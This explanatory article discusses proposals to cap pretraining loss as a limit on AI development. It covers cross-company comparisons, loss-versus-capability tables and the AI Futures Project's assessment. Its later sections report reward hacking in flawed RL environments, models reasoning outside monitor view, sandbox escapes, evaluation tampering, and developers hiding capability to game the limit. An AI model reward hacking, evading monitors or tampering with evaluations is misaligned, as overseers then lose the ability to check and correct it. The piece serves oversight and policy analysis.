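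The right-hand column is the weakest part of the table. OpenAI does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and, by its own account, may not be testing for it. thezvi accepts Pachocki's story about mathematics but doubts that the lower loss caused the jump, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself lists perplexity's failure to correspond to any task people care about as a weakness. A limit of 0.70 would then be a guess about where something unforeseen might happen. Supporters answer that nobody can write an evaluation for an ability nobody has foreseen, so a general measure may be the only warning available.

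### Advantages over compute and benchmarks

A developer that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute can drop below a compute threshold, but the model's loss stays the same. This matters now that Anthropic has disclosed frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Under a limit on loss, a developer that reached 0.70 with 10^25 FLOP would be treated the same as one that needed 10^27, and officials wouldn't have to estimate algorithmic efficiency or decide whether synthetic data counts. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute alone.

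As with compute, a developer could tell before paying for the chips that a planned model would cross the limit, because it can forecast loss from smaller runs. Loss also falls gradually during pretraining, so the developer could stop the run just above the limit. It could do both before reinforcement learning starts, while ordinary capability tests are still of little use.

Loss has also lasted longer than benchmarks. OpenAI has tracked it on held-out text for years, while the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. But loss has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Two programmers asked for the same function will name their variables differently, and no model, however intelligent, can predict with certainty which names come next.

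Pachocki doesn't know where the floor is, and he expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach it. Suppose the floor is 0.60. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would then remove 38% of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.64 would remove 60% of the remainder. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow a larger jump in ability at each step. To prevent this, the limits would have to get closer together as loss falls, but nobody can yet calculate how quickly.

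### Comparing one developer with another

OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.732 with an unreleased model in November 2026. Anthropic's fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 to 0.225 with its strongest internal model, according to 机器之心. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the shapes of the curves can be compared but the values can't.

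Part of the trouble is the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict. The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes (one for each ordinary English letter), which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes and its loss is 0.80 nats per token, while another's average three bytes and its loss is 0.60. The two models predict the text equally well, at 0.29 bits per byte, even though the second company's loss per token is lower.

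In the only direct comparison so far, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Suleyman called that access a special case, and suggested that companies with different tokenisers might need to report bits per byte and would need other test data.

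Bits per byte can't correct for the choice of text. OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of its own code. A rival's model that wasn't trained on code written in OpenAI's style would probably predict that code worse than an equally capable OpenAI model, so it would appear to have more room under a common limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, consider this a minor problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, because they think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset for every frontier company.

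thezvi thinks the first figures needn't be comparable at all, since what matters initially is how far each company's models have moved relative to their predecessors. That would be enough for a simple freeze, in which every developer promises not to go below its own lowest loss. Such a freeze would also preserve the ranking on the day it began. Microsoft, at 0.819, would have to stay behind OpenAI at 0.732, and it is hard to see why a company in that position would sign. A common limit would let it catch up, but only if the companies had solved the measurement problem.

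### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, 12 days after Pachocki's post. thezvi had thought securities law might delay its publication until 14 December, because Anthropic had just listed its shares. Kaplan praised Pachocki's contribution and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that basing a limit on it has serious drawbacks.

His main evidence is a comparison of loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures finished models. The figures below come from 机器之心.

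| Model | Loss, on its developer's scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, because the gains came from large-scale reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed in 2023 to keep loss above 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

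Pachocki had already conceded that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining, but his account of how models work suggests a partial defence of limits based on loss. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and reinforcement learning brings them out. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and the methods that produced o3 might have raised its score above 137. If so, blocking GPT-4.5 before o3 would have been less foolish than it looks. This doesn't justify a limit on loss alone, though, because o3 was the model that people could actually use.

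The Claude models of 2026 show a closer connection:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Except for the internal model from August, these seven models rank in the same order by loss as by score. Within one company and one year, then, loss is a good guide to which model is better but a poor guide to how much better. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, while between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.006 and the score rose by only 2 points. Rounding makes the 0.002 figure uncertain, but not by enough to explain the sevenfold difference in points gained per unit of loss.

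The two companies' loss curves also sped up by different amounts. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from then until November. That is a doubling, though the estimate is crude because it uses only three points. METR's figure for OpenAI is sevenfold. These ratios don't depend on the scale each company uses for loss. A rule based on acceleration in loss would therefore have given a much stronger signal at OpenAI, although Anthropic's two newest internal models scored higher on AECI than anything OpenAI had released. The AECI comparison slightly favours Anthropic, which tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

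### Making a model look worse

Developers normally want a better score and may train on leaked answers to get one. A limit on loss reverses this incentive, because a company near the limit gains from a worse score. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

His examples don't require outright cheating. Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually shrink the adjustments to the model's parameters, which lowers the loss. A company could shrink them less and finish with a higher loss, yet have a model that is little worse after reinforcement learning. It could add other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't build text one token at a time. It could even leave the test data in a format that doesn't match the training data.

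Larsen and colleagues describe a cruder trick. A company could train a capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite. An infinite loss would be obvious, but a milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a certain token makes up one in every 200 tokens, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001 when it could have given 0.5. Each occurrence adds ln 500, or 6.2, to the total loss, so the average loss rises by 0.031. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, and OpenAI's unreleased November model.

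Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the pretraining code and datasets, and perhaps briefly train the model further to recover any ability its developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant gaming. They are less sure about honest changes, such as using a new tokeniser or training a model to predict several tokens at once, because it may be unclear whether these count as gaming.

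Kaplan prefers an index of finished models because manipulating it would hurt a company more. Neither customers nor a company's own staff use pretraining loss directly, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse. Kaplan argues that to lower an ECI score, a company must either make its product worse or lie, and an auditor can catch a lie. The argument has merit, but a developer can also lower its score by not tuning its models to the benchmarks, which needn't harm the product much. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models scored below their real ability for that reason, without any intention to deceive. The index is also available only after reinforcement learning, whereas pretraining loss is available early enough for a company to postpone that training.

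### Pushing development into reinforcement learning

A limit on one stage of training gives companies a reason to spend more on the others. Kaplan expects that developers facing a limit on pretraining loss would apply very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. They might also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

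He believes this would be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a simulated task with its own rewards. If the rewards in one are badly designed, heavy training teaches the model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that there is evidence flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

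Anthropic's other evidence comes from automated audits of four models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest pretrained base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls these results preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being evaluated, which may have improved its score. Comparing four models that differ in size also doesn't test his main claim. To test it, Anthropic would need to bring a small pretrained model up to Fable's abilities with extra reinforcement learning and then audit both.

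Pachocki has the opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which gives monitors that read the reasoning less evidence. This is why his example of a milestone is a replacement for those monitors. Kaplan concedes much of the point. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote there when asked to. But Kaplan replies that monitors can improve too, and that if they improve at the same rate as the models, they could still track specific misconduct such as sandbox escapes or tampering with evaluations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

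Which danger is greater depends on whether a stronger monitor can make up for reasoning that the watched model no longer writes down, and neither company has published measurements of this. A monitor can still see what an agent does, but the agent's intentions are harder to detect, and they matter most before it has done anything wrong.

### Several measures at once

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures. The first is the finished model's capability on an index such as the ECI. The second is a direct test of whether the model can evade monitoring. The third is how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are in it.

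Adding a second measure changes which of the OpenAI models above would be stopped. Suppose developers had agreed to stop any model with a loss below 0.89 or an AECI above 145. GPT-4.5 would cross the loss limit and o3 would cross only the AECI limit, while GPT-4o and o1 would pass. The second limit doesn't help a company that thinks its model was stopped needlessly, as OpenAI might have thought of GPT-4.5, and each added limit is another way for a model to be stopped.

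The measures also become available at different times. A company knows a model's loss before post-training, its ECI score only afterwards, and its effect on research only once staff have used it. By then the model may have helped build the next one. Kaplan therefore pairs the measures with the waiting period Amodei proposed and embedded evaluators who can test models that outsiders never see. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

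### The AI Futures Project's assessment

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but less good than other proposals for slowing down.

Their biggest reservation is that a cap on loss doesn't stop research. Companies would keep finding better training methods that they weren't allowed to use at full scale, and these unused advances would build up into an "overhang". Rivals could steal the methods, and if the limit were relaxed or a company broke it, progress could quickly return to something near its old path. At the growth rates used earlier, a company's compute would grow 4.5-fold and its efficiency threefold in a year, so a company that waited a year could increase its effective compute 13.5-fold in a single run.

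Almost any slowdown creates some overhang. Companies that move chips from capabilities work to safety work can move them back, and companies that delay using a finished model can still use it later. Larsen and colleagues argue that a temporary slowdown is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They also note that there might never be a sudden jump in progress if the limits last or loosen gradually. Pachocki's version would create slightly less overhang than a cap on all capabilities because post-training could continue, although Kaplan is worried about exactly that gap in the limits.

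They share his concern about post-training and go further, arguing that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. A lasting slowdown would therefore have to limit more than perplexity. They would be much more enthusiastic if the proposal also restricted progress in pretraining methods. But a regulator would find it far harder to check what a company's researchers have discovered than to check its model's loss.

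Even so, they would like frontier companies to adopt a limit now, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that even a first standard with loopholes gives everyone something to amend. They don't worry much that we don't know what abilities a model with a particular loss will have, because they think AI development should slow down anyway, given the state of alignment research and security. Someone who doesn't share that view has less reason to accept an arbitrary limit.

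### What the two companies would have to settle

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Both have published loss figures and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Pachocki's proposal always included "other measurements", and Kaplan's includes loss. They disagree over whether reaching a certain loss should require a company to stop, or should be an early signal that something else needs checking. This reflects a deeper disagreement over whether better pretraining or heavier reinforcement learning is the more dangerous way to make progress.

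Other developers would also have to agree to a cap. Hindustan Times asks whether companies that publish open-weight models would accept one, and International Business Times lists Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit among the rivals that would need to consent. Two companies could still start by giving their figures to a common auditor, who could score every model on the same private text in bits per byte before anyone set a limit.

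Developers may have little time to agree on limits. OpenAI's unreleased model has a pretraining loss of 0.732, and 0.70 is the top of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the rate it has since February 2026, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, in early February 2027. At the rate before February 2026, it would take about 17 months. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January.
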